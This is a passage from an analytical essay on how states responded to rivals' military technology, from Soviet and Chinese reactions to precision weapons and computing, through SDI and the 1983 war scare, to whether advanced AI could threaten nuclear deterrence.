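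American officials noticed the Soviets' anxiety and tried to increase it. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, explained this in his foreword to *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich 2002), an assessment written for his office in 1992. His staff had decided it would be useful to "intensify those concerns" by investing further in the systems that worried the Soviets. This policy made sense only if they expected the Soviets to respond by spending money or changing their plans, not by attacking.

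Ogarkov gave some grounds for that expectation. *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War* (FitzGerald, 1986) traces his published statements from 1977 to 1985. He said several times that neither superpower could disarm the other, and that only "suicides" would gamble on a nuclear first strike. Guided weapons endangered the Soviet Union's plan for winning a war in Europe, but not its ability to retaliate. Soviet marshals had propaganda reasons to sound confident in public, and other parts of the government were less calm. The KGB, for example, used a computer model of the balance of power to look for signs of danger. Still, Ogarkov acted on his stated view by preparing for a long conventional war in which both sides would have the new weapons.

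### Ogarkov's reforms

If NATO was going to bomb the later waves of a Soviet attack, the Soviet army needed to get those waves to the front sooner. The General Staff planned to send armoured groups through NATO's lines early in a war to attack its command posts and nuclear weapons from behind. It practised this in the Zapad-81 exercise, and in 1983 its troops trained for a war in which both sides had guided weapons. From 1984 they also held large defensive exercises. Soviet theorists thought defence had become more effective because a defender could now hit an attacker's forces before they reached the front.

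Ogarkov lost his post in September 1984, and Western observers widely believed the reason was that he had pushed too hard for new technology. FitzGerald found no evidence that the Soviet military disagreed about the importance of that technology. The defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had himself written that a modern army must prepare for weapons that did not yet exist. But FitzGerald worked from books and articles that the authorities had allowed to be published, and these were unlikely to mention a quarrel over money.

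*The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* describes a bitter personal rift between Ustinov and Ogarkov over procurement, the invasion of Afghanistan and Ustinov's efforts to control the General Staff. By the early 1980s the General Staff was also asking for a larger budget and for military control over industrial priorities. At a conference in June 1983, Ustinov warned against rushing untested ideas into practice, while Ogarkov attacked bureaucracy. They probably agreed that the technology mattered but disagreed about who should direct the reform and how fast it should go.

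War on the Rocks instead reports that news of Assault Breaker led Ogarkov to recommend a "strategic pause" in Soviet procurement. Both accounts could be true if he wanted to stop buying old equipment and spend the money on new systems.

Soviet industry could not have supplied what Ogarkov wanted in any case. He admitted in the mid-1980s that the new weapons were not available in sufficient quantities. In Afghanistan, Soviet forces connected reconnaissance, command and firepower in only a few local operations. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, was unwilling to pay for a huge rearmament.

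Leslie Gelb, a journalist at *The New York Times*, wrote in 1992 that Marshal Ogarkov had told him privately nine years earlier that American children played with computers, while many offices in the Soviet defence ministry had none. Ogarkov doubted that the Soviet Union could catch up without an economic revolution, and he wondered whether that was possible without a political one. Gelb published the account after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when it looked prophetic, but it is consistent with what Ogarkov was writing in the 1980s.

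### Copied machines and stolen secrets

The Soviet Union had been trying to catch up by copying since the late 1960s. The Soviet government and its East European allies decided to make machines compatible with IBM's System/360 family of computers, which IBM had announced in 1964. The first compatible machines appeared in the early 1970s and gave Soviet users access to a large stock of existing software. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the best Soviet computer of the time, the BESM-6, opposed the plan because he feared it would hold back Soviet designers. IBM had announced its next family of computers by 1970, before the copies were ready.

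Soviet engineers also copied the smaller computers of the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation. In the 1980s the firm's designers etched a line of Russian, roughly "VAX: when you care enough to steal the very best," on one of their chips for anyone who took it apart.

Much of the information came from spies. A branch of the KGB collected Western technology according to lists of what Soviet industry needed. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in that branch, began giving its documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. President Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about the source that July. Vetrov delivered about 4,000 documents in all. From the documents, the Americans learned how systematic the theft was and exactly what the Soviets still wanted.

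### Export controls and the pipeline story

The United States and its allies had restricted exports to communist countries since 1950 through a committee called CoCom, which required approval for sales of computers above set performance limits. A Pentagon panel led by Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued in 1976 that design and manufacturing knowledge mattered more than finished products, because a country that could make its own chips would not need to buy them. The United States now applies a similar idea to China by restricting chip-making equipment as well as chips.

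The export controls did not always work. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg illegally sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which American officials said helped it make quieter submarine propellers. It is difficult to say how much the controls slowed Soviet computing overall, because poor manufacturing, secrecy and central planning also held it back.

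Vetrov's documents let Washington do more than restrict sales. Gus Weiss, who worked on the National Security Council staff, wrote in a CIA journal in 1996 that the Americans had let the Soviets obtain doctored goods. He listed altered computer chips that ended up in military equipment, flawed turbines for a gas pipeline and defective plans that disrupted factories. Thomas Reed, a former air force secretary who had also served on the council's staff, claimed in his 2004 memoir, *At the Abyss*, that sabotaged control software had caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in the summer of 1982.

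The explosion Reed described is doubtful. Weiss did not mention it, and nobody has produced a Soviet record or satellite picture that confirms it. Vasily Pchelintsev, a former KGB official in the region, said that the only blast there that year happened in the spring, that faulty construction caused it, and that workers repaired the damage within a day. The scheme to supply bad chips is better supported, although the main account comes from one of the people who ran it.

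If the story of the chips is true, the sabotage is the nearest thing to a preventive attack on a rival's computing, because the Americans meant to keep Soviet industry from catching up. It depended on the Soviets stealing the chips and installing them themselves. The sabotage came from the country that was ahead, which risked little because the Soviets could hardly complain without admitting to the theft.

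### China after the Gulf War

In 1991 American aircraft and missiles helped destroy much of Iraq's army in six weeks. Many Chinese officers had expected a long ground war with heavy losses. Iraq had bought many of its tanks from China and the Soviet Union, so the officers could see how their own forces might have fared.

Krepinevich thought the Americans had used only a fraction of their new systems' potential and had needed almost six months to put them together. But Chinese planners had to worry about what the next war would look like. The official formula for the kind of war China should prepare for changed several times over the following decades.

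| Year | War to prepare for | Where China announced it |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Local wars under modern, especially high-technology, conditions | New strategic guideline under Jiang Zemin |
| 2004 | Local wars under "informatised" conditions | Defence white paper |
| 2015 | "Informatised" local wars | Defence white paper |
| 2019 | "Informatised" war, with "intelligentised" war on the horizon | Defence white paper |

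In "informatised" war, networks link sensors, commanders and weapons, much as in the reconnaissance-strike complex. The change of wording in 2015 made information the central feature of war instead of one of its conditions. "Intelligentised" war adds AI to the networks. At the Communist Party congress in October 2017, President Xi Jinping called for faster work on it.

China bought fighters, submarines and destroyers from Russia and learned to copy some of them. It built its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, so that its weapons would not depend on American GPS. Its agents also stole designs. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in an American court to helping hackers take data about military aircraft from US defence contractors.

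The Chinese armed forces also reorganised, which the Soviets had found hard. They cut hundreds of thousands of troops, and at the end of 2015 they created a Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and electronic warfare, which they broke up in 2024. In 2020, 27 years after the guideline on high-technology war, the defence ministry announced that the forces had "basically" completed mechanisation, the stage before informatisation.

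China did better than the Soviet Union, mainly because its civilian economy was growing quickly and making electronics for the whole world. Beijing had factories and engineers that Ogarkov never had. It could also buy many Western components legally, because the United States and its allies traded with it far more freely than they had with Moscow.

### Why nobody attacked the computers

Neither Ogarkov's writings nor his General Staff's studies describe a plan to attack American laboratories or chip factories in peacetime to stop their progress, and no such Chinese plan has become public. Both countries' most sensitive military archives remain closed, so a secret study may exist. But Soviet officials hinted openly at bombing China's nuclear plants in 1969, and they made no comparable threat against American computing.

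Moscow and Beijing did plan to attack military networks in a war. *Emerging Technology for Conventional Deterrence*, a paper released by the CIA, describes Soviet missiles that could reach targets deep in NATO territory and electronic warfare meant to delay or confuse NATO's command systems. According to Krepinevich, Russian theorists also thought that a defender might have to begin with pre-emptive strikes, because waiting for the enemy's first blow could lose the war. China practised for the same kind of fighting when it destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile in January 2007. These preparations were meant to blind an enemy who was already fighting or about to fight, and would not have prevented the United States from building better computers.

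Computing was a poor target for a preventive attack partly because it improved gradually, without the large, sudden shift in power that can make attacking worthwhile. Each new generation of chips helped the Americans a little, and the Soviets could hope to copy it before the advantage became serious. Even Ogarkov thought the revolution needed new doctrine, training and organisation, which would take both sides years.

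The industry was also mostly civilian. The firms that made chips for missiles sold similar ones to banks and toy makers, so an attack on them would have been an attack on the American economy. They were spread over many sites in the United States, with competitors in Japan and Europe. Destroying one plant would have caused shortages, but engineers would still have known how to build another. The Soviet Union was also stealing technology from these companies, so an attack would have left it with fewer new machines to copy.

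Above all, nobody could say when it would be too late to act against a rival's military computing. American officials debated striking China before its first nuclear test, and Begin had to bomb Osirak before the reactor started. Computing had no such deadline, so a government would have had no reason to act in one year rather than another. Krepinevich guessed in 1992 that the revolution might have begun with the transistor in the 1950s and might continue for another ten or twenty years.

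Nuclear deterrence alone may explain why the Soviet Union and China did not attack the chip factories in California. The United States had nuclear weapons, so a strike would have risked nuclear war, however good a target the factories made. Japan is a partial comparison because it had no nuclear weapons when it overtook the United States in memory chips in the 1980s. Washington responded with trade threats and a 1986 semiconductor agreement. But Japan was an ally, so its case is weak evidence of how a hostile power would have behaved.

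### AI as a general-purpose technology

Some scholars expect AI to spread through armed forces much as computing did. Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is "an enabler", broader than a missile, a submarine or a tank. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) quotes him and develops the idea into a theory of "general-purpose military transformations". In this theory, such a transformation works through many small effects across the armed forces rather than one decisive weapon. It also strengthens the factories that supply them, and its largest effects come only after decades.

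Their main example is electricity. Navies and armies used it for searchlights, telegraphs, radios and firing guns. In American manufacturing, electric motors provided under 5 per cent of installed horsepower in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919, which allowed factories to produce weapons in enormous numbers. Yet radar, perhaps the most important military use, appeared only around the Second World War, about half a century after Heinrich Hertz showed that radio waves reflect off objects. The US Navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, partly because captains disliked receiving orders at sea.

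People at the time were bad at predicting this. Popular writers expected electric rays that would kill whole armies. In the 1930s, rumours that Germany had a "death ray" led the British Air Ministry to consult the physicist Robert Watson-Watt. He thought such a weapon unlikely and suggested using radio to detect aircraft instead, which led to British radar. The fear of a decisive weapon was mistaken, but it led to useful research and did not provoke an attack on Germany.

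Horowitz disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about which states gain from AI. Horowitz suggested that if commercial firms lead AI development, the technology may spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces, though he also listed reasons why it might not. Ding and Dafoe think a general-purpose technology favours states with a strong civilian industry. They compare Britain with Russia before the First World War. Russia's army sponsored electrical research and bought equipment, but it had few trained electricians and depended on foreign suppliers. In 1914 the Germans read its radio messages before the battle of Tannenberg, where they took about 100,000 prisoners. Russia did much better with submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills, so general backwardness cannot fully explain its problems with electrical technology.

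They acknowledge that electricity is only one case, but Soviet computing fits their theory well. Ogarkov's staff understood the military uses of computers earlier than most Americans did, but this made little difference because the Soviet Union lacked an industry to supply them. China's later progress also fits the theory. On either view, a state that is behind in AI has time to respond. It should train engineers and build up its industry, or copy quickly if AI spreads as rapidly as Horowitz describes. It would gain little from bombing a laboratory.

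Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful applications, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. A model can improve in months, while a hospital or an army takes years to change how it works, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect the large effects of AI to take decades, as those of electricity did.

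### If AI does the research

The main reply is that AI may be able to do research itself, whereas people had to invent electrical technologies such as radar. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Ding and Dafoe estimated that AI's gestation period might last until around the 2050s if it began in the early 2010s and followed electricity's timetable. They noted that this period seems to have shortened with successive technologies, but they did not consider AI that speeds up its own development.

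How much time this would save depends on what caused the delay. Suppose a forty-year delay consists of twenty years spent waiting for related inventions and twenty spent changing organisations. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the wait for inventions would shrink to two years and the total delay to 22. AI might also write software, train staff and redesign factories. If that halved the time for organisational change, the total would fall to 12 years. To reduce it to four, AI would have to make organisational change ten times faster too.

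The sceptics therefore have a strong case about armed forces as a whole, but a weaker one if one or two inventions could upset the military balance without widespread adoption. An army needs decades to put computers into every unit, but a small team could use a new method of breaking into an enemy's command network as soon as it worked. Ding and Dafoe accept that there will be specialised military uses of AI, but their theory is about the combined effect of many applications, so it will not reassure a government that fears a single breakthrough.

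Frontier AI also differs from older computing in ways that make it easier to treat as a target. Developers train the largest models in a small number of large data centres, using chips made by a few companies. Developers also describe AGI and superintelligence as goals they might reach by a certain year. A rival government that believes in such an endpoint will start to look for the last date on which it could still act, whether or not the endpoint exists.

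## Reagan's missile defence plan and the war scare of 1983

While Marshal Ogarkov was trying to equip the Soviet army with guided weapons, his government had a more basic fear about American technology. On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced that the United States would look for a way to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. It never produced a working shield, but Soviet officials had to decide how to respond years before anyone could know that. They were already worried about a surprise attack, and in November some of their forces went on alert during a NATO exercise.

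### What the shield would have had to do

Recent experiments with beam weapons had encouraged Reagan, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*, though he guessed in his diary that the work might take twenty years or more. An intercontinental missile is easy to see during the few minutes its engines burn, but a defender needs weapons in space to reach it then. The missile then releases its warheads and any decoys, which coast through space for about twenty minutes and can look alike to a distant sensor. The last chance to stop the warheads comes in the final minute or so, after the air has slowed or burned up the lighter decoys.

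SDI's planners hoped to attack missiles at every stage of their flight. Suppose the Soviet Union launched 7,000 warheads, about as many as it had in the late 1970s, and each of three layers of defence stopped 70 per cent of those that reached it. Then 2.7 per cent, or about 190 warheads, would get through, which could still destroy every large American city. If each layer stopped 90 per cent, only seven would get through. But these figures hold only if the layers fail independently, and a mistake in software that they shared could disable all three.

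David Parnas, a computer scientist with long experience of military software, resigned in 1985 from a panel that advised the SDI office on computing. He argued that nobody could ever trust the missile defence software. Programmers would have to guess how Soviet missiles and decoys would behave, and they could not realistically test the whole system without a nuclear war. Large programs usually become reliable after users have found the faults, but this one would have to work the first time, in a battle too short for repairs.

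The panel replied that the software was feasible if each battle station could fight largely on its own, so that a fault in one would not spread. This addressed the worry about shared faults better than the worry about testing. Engineers could shoot at a few test missiles, but they could not rehearse an attack by thousands of warheads with decoys the Soviets had designed to fool the defence.

### Alarm in Moscow

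The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, responded in *Pravda* within days. He said that the plan might look defensive to a layman, but that the United States was also improving its offensive missiles to acquire "a nuclear first-strike capability".

A leaky shield could be more useful to a country that attacked first. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, drew on American computer simulations of a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, in which the surviving Soviet forces could deliver only about 1,500 warheads. The three defensive layers, each stopping 70 per cent of the warheads that reached it, would let through about 40. Those would still kill millions, but Soviet planners could not be certain that this prospect would deter an American president in a crisis.

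American intelligence reasoned in the same way about Soviet defences. Analysts thought Moscow would have little confidence in its missile defences against a full American attack, but would value them against a weakened American retaliation. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017), the fullest archival study of the Soviet response, quotes this estimate from the period.

Soviet officials also considered SDI together with new American missiles accurate enough to destroy missile silos. Using East European and Soviet archives, Miles found in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that they feared these missiles would destroy most of the Soviet force and SDI would stop the rest. In January 1985 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told his American counterpart that the threat was "clear almost to the point of being primitive".

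At first, however, the Soviet government did little about SDI in practice. Podvig worked from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The commission in charge of arms production planned about twenty meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none concerned the American plan. In August the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against space weapons and stopped testing its own anti-satellite weapons, but Podvig traces both steps to earlier efforts. Soviet leaders spent most of a year denouncing a plan that Reagan had announced in a speech but did not formally establish as SDI until January 1984.

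### Scientists and arms makers

A Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that the United States was unlikely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000. Soviet scientists knew how hard the problem was because they had worked in the 1970s on a laser meant to destroy incoming warheads. The government closed that project in 1978 because the laser was not good enough. Velikhov and his colleagues also argued in published reports that the Soviet Union could defeat a space-based shield for far less than the shield would cost to build.

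Despite their advice, the Soviet defence industry asked for a missile shield of its own. In July 1985 the government approved two large research programmes, one on ground-based missile defences and the other on weapons in space. It did not commit to deploying anything, but wanted the necessary technology by 1995 in case it decided to build a defence in several layers.

Most of the projects were older than SDI. Soviet designers had been working since 1976 on Skif, a laser that would attack satellites from orbit. The space programme also included almost every Soviet launcher and satellite then in development, and the Mir space station. Podvig thinks the industry probably put these projects under the anti-SDI heading to make their funding more secure. The US Air Force had similarly gained from high estimates of Soviet missiles.

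The Kataev papers give little support to the argument, made by some admirers of Reagan, that the cost of competing with SDI broke the Soviet economy. The most expensive Soviet projects would have gone ahead without SDI, and most of the others never got beyond research on paper.

### Reykjavik

Mikhail Gorbachev met Reagan in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986 and offered to halve the two countries' long-range nuclear forces and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. By the last afternoon the two men were discussing the abolition of all nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev insisted that the United States keep its work on space-based defences inside the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they went home without an agreement.

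Reagan had promised to share the finished technology. Gorbachev answered that he could not take this seriously, since the United States would not even share milking machines. Reagan may have been sincere, but his offer had a commitment problem, because a later president with a working shield would have had no need to honour it.

The restriction to the laboratory would have affected Soviet plans too. Skif-DM, a test spacecraft for the orbiting laser, was almost ready and carried equipment for tracking targets in space. After Reykjavik, Soviet officials cancelled the experiments that looked like weapon tests, and the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, approved the launch only at the last moment. The spacecraft lifted off on 15 May 1987 but failed to reach orbit because of an error in its guidance software. Podvig thinks the failure probably saved the Soviet Union from a diplomatic setback.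 He also argues that Soviet leaders wanted limits on SDI partly because they doubted they could control their own arms industry without such limits.

Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, always felt the programme helped to end the Cold War. His later research on the Reykjavik summit, described in the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, found deception, misunderstandings and missed opportunities. Podvig's view that SDI made disarmament harder fits the summit better, because Gorbachev withdrew large concessions when Reagan would not limit SDI.

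### Cheaper answers

Two days after the summit, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on countermeasures. They presented a detailed plan in July 1987. New engines would burn for a shorter time, giving the defence less time to shoot. Missiles would rotate and carry heat-absorbing material, so a laser could not easily burn through one spot. Another design replaced a missile's single second stage with five to ten smaller ones, which would give the defence many targets soon after launch. Other weapons would attack the shield's satellites directly.

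Most of these ideas used proven technology and cost relatively little. In Podvig's account, they gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop making arms reductions depend on limits to SDI. In December 1987, Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, although Reagan had not given up SDI.

The Soviet Union never deployed the missile countermeasures, which it had planned to use only if arms control failed, but some of the work continued. In 1990, engineers twice flew a gliding warhead designed to avoid missile defences. Russia tested it again in 2004 and presented it as an answer to newer American defences.

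The Soviet plans included attacks on satellites but, as far as Podvig reports, no sabotage or bombing of American laboratories. One reason is that the Soviet Union had time. Its scientists did not expect American beam weapons before about 2000, and its engineers could put countermeasures into the missiles due in the mid-1990s. Even if the United States started to build a shield, its satellites would be exposed while it assembled them in orbit. American nuclear weapons would also have strongly deterred an earlier attack. The case shows that research alone can make a nuclear power fear for its deterrent, but that it may still prefer countermeasures and negotiation to force. It would have less time for either if AI could quickly design a defence that worked, which the next section discusses.

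### Operation RYAN

The Soviet fear of a surprise attack predated SDI. In May 1981, almost two years before Reagan's speech, Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. The KGB and military intelligence began looking for signs of such an attack, an effort called RYAN after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

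The Soviet Union had an enormous arsenal, but much of it was vulnerable. The advisory board wrote that no Soviet bombers were ready for immediate take-off and that only 15 to 18 per cent of the missile submarines were usually at sea. Most of the missiles in silos could be launched within minutes, but only the country's top leaders could give the order, and Andropov became gravely ill in the autumn of 1983.

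The planned deployment of American Pershing II missiles in West Germany made this worse. The Soviets calculated that the missiles would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. The Pershing II had a range of about 1,800 km and could not have reached Moscow from its planned sites, but Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500 km. As with the missile gap, a mistake about a real weapon increased fear of how a rival meant to use it.

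In February 1983 the KGB told its London office to report every two weeks on preparations for an attack, even if there was nothing new. The KGB expected seven to ten days to pass between NATO's preliminary decision and the strike. Officers had to watch military bases and government offices, but also banks, slaughterhouses and blood drives. Other RYAN indicators included full car parks at government buildings and museums moving their treasures to safety.

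Many of these signs had ordinary explanations. In March 1984 Moscow praised the London office for a report on a local campaign for blood donors. The officers who wrote such reports did not believe an attack was coming, but they sent what headquarters wanted, usually without context. The board called this a self-reinforcing cycle, in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried.

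### The computer model

The KGB also had a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength. According to the board, specialists developed it in the mid-1970s because the KGB was finding the balance harder to judge. About 200 employees updated its data, and the Politburo reportedly received its results once a month. The model combined military, economic and political factors into a single score, with American strength fixed at 100.

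| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the model gave by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The board's review also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks, but censors blacked out the words before it, so readers cannot tell who made it. The board found no sign that the model was connected to Soviet war plans or that the Politburo had based any plans on its results.

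A Soviet attack prompted by this score would have been preventive rather than pre-emptive, because a low score indicated only long-term decline, not an imminent American attack. The KGB blurred this distinction by assuming that the United States might be tempted to attack if it had decisive superiority.

The score was also a poor measure of deterrence. A country with a weak economy can still deter an attack if enough of its warheads would survive one, which is why Ogarkov thought a first strike would be suicidal. The Soviet government therefore had good reasons for confidence even while its intelligence service was calculating how much danger it faced.

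Miles doubts that RYAN had much influence. He describes it as a research project in 1983, run by a KGB institute rather than the agency's operational departments. The Soviet Union and its allies did not agree on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told the East Germans that the most important decisions about the project had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, considered RYAN a waste of time.

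The accounts conflict less if they are partly about different things. Most of Miles's evidence concerns the system for detecting an imminent attack, while the board's scores came from a model of the long-term balance. The KGB could have been running this model while it was still designing the detection system. But the board's description of the model depends heavily on sources that are still secret, so outsiders cannot check how seriously the Politburo took the scores.

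### Able Archer

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. In October the United States invaded Grenada, a Caribbean island with a Marxist government. On 7 November, when the first of the new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe, NATO began Able Archer, an annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons.

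In the exercise's fictional scenario, Soviet troops invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. The 1983 version added a test of a new way to send nuclear release orders and a scenario that took NATO forces through every stage from normal readiness to general alert. The board also heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

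The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, flew more than 36 intelligence missions, far more than during earlier Able Archers. Soviet units used helicopters to move nuclear weapons out of storage, and air forces suspended nearly all other flights, probably to have more aircraft ready for combat. Some aircraft were on ten minutes' notice around the clock. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising American readiness. The Soviet alert ended by 11 November.

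### What the alert meant

American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not believed there was a real danger of imminent war. They thought Moscow was exaggerating the threat to frighten Western voters and stop the new missiles. Perroots disagreed, and a letter he wrote on leaving office in 1989 led the advisory board to look at the evidence again.

The board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews. It concluded that Soviet fear of a first strike was real and that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger". It believed some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer an attack made under cover of the exercise. But it admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to judge and that American intelligence had found no sign of large-scale preparations for war.

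Defenders of the review point to the board's unusual access to secret files. The National Security Archive, which spent twelve years getting the review released, called it the strongest evidence yet that the danger was real. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* (2015) treated it as a damning account of how poorly American analysts had understood the Soviet Union.

Miles objects that American files can show only what Americans thought the Soviets feared. He traces most accounts of a near-war to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. East European archives suggest less alarm. Warsaw Pact intelligence had watched similar exercises in earlier years and knew what they were for. When the alliance's defence ministers met in 1983, they discussed the West's growing military strength, not an imminent attack. Kryuchkov later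 called the shooting down of the airliner the most dangerous moment of the decade, and other Soviet officials' memoirs do not mention Able Archer.

The evidence about Andropov's views is mixed. Two months after his warning to the KGB in 1981, he told the head of the East German secret police that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought it wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without fighting. That was a serious fear, but it gave him no reason to expect a missile attack during an exercise.

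Miles has the better case about Soviet leaders, although the KGB's archives are still largely closed. No known document shows that these leaders mistook Able Archer for an attack or considered striking first. The Soviet alert is harder to dismiss, because moving nuclear weapons went beyond propaganda. Commanders may have taken precautions that the Politburo thought unnecessary. Those precautions could still have become dangerous if American commanders had matched each Soviet step.

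The board advised analysts to estimate how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. That advice is sound even if the board misjudged the Soviet leaders. If ignoring a real Soviet fear is ten times worse than taking needless precautions over a pretended one, precautions make sense once the chance that the fear is real exceeds about 9 per cent.

Reagan reached a similar conclusion without a calculation. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that someone should tell them nobody in Washington intended to do it. Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks that month when the new missiles arrived in Europe, but a year later the two governments agreed to restart negotiations, with weapons in space on the agenda.

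## Whether advanced AI could threaten the survival of a nuclear-armed state

Reagan's missile shield made Soviet leaders fear for their nuclear deterrent years before anyone could know whether the shield would work. A rival's advanced AI could cause the same fear, and some writers on superintelligence think the fear would be justified. A nuclear-armed state can tolerate a rival with a bigger economy and a better army as long as it can still destroy the rival's cities, so it has most to fear from AI that could take this ability away.

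### What a nuclear deterrent protects

If two rivals both have second-strike capability, meaning each could devastate the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack, a first strike by either would be suicidal. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained deterrence this way in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in November 2025. She and Sam Winter-Levy, both of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had written a *Foreign Affairs* article about AI and nuclear deterrence.

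*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, contains conflicting views on how dangerous the race to AGI is. James Fearon, whose work on the causes of war the first section described, argues in it that AI will not undo what nuclear weapons did to international politics. Before 1945 a state needed a large economy, a large army or strong allies to be safe from invasion. North Korea's population is about 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

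Fearon compares an intense conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most, and one between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the issue.

A working nuclear deterrent limits what a rival could do with advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call an AI advantage that leaves the deterrent intact "subnuclear dominance". It might come from a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, or from much better drones. They use "strategic monopoly" only for an advantage that also negates the other state's nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear power, only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense.

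Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects an advantage of this size. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares a lead of one to three years to the American advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so we can learn little from the comparison about how a nuclear power would fare.

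A nuclear-armed state could lose a great deal to a rival with more advanced AI and still survive. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes an America that has lost the AI race and can no longer win conventional wars far from home. It could not credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory. Its survival would be in danger only if its rival could escape retaliation. Lalwani lists three ways to do that: destroy all the weapons, block the order to fire them, or shoot down the missiles.

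### Finding and destroying every weapon

Strategists call an attack that destroys a rival's whole arsenal a "splendid first strike". Missile silos have known positions, so the hardest part is finding the submarines and the launchers that move by road. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could locate even the quietest submarines through better sensors and data analysis. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly imagine a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide. Aschenbrenner also suggests that millions of mouse-sized drones might cross the border unnoticed and sabotage the weapons.

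*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a state could track submarines and missile trucks with more familiar equipment. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers could find even a stationary submarine in clear weather, down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine, while the radar satellites also tracked missile trucks. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That could weaken the moral objection that helped restrain the United States in the 1950s.

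AI seems better suited to finding truck-mounted missile launchers than submarines. According to Winter-Levy, the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. It also has pictures of many Chinese launchers, because China shows them in parades. Software trained on this material might shrink an attacker's search area by orders of magnitude. Defenders could respond with netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster trucks. In a crisis, they could also shoot down satellites.

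Physics makes submarines hard to detect. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and the low-frequency sound that travels far underwater becomes distorted on the way. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. Navies can also mislead listeners with decoys that play recordings of a submarine.

The attacker's larger problem is that it must find nearly all of the state's nuclear weapons. Suppose the state has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, it will destroy all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. To raise that to 99 per cent, it would need about a 99.9 per cent chance against each submarine. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry up to 200 warheads.

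The chances for each submarine might not be independent, however. A method that could detect submarines anywhere in the ocean would expose them all, but an unnoticed flaw in it might spare them all, so the whole attack would depend on that one method working.

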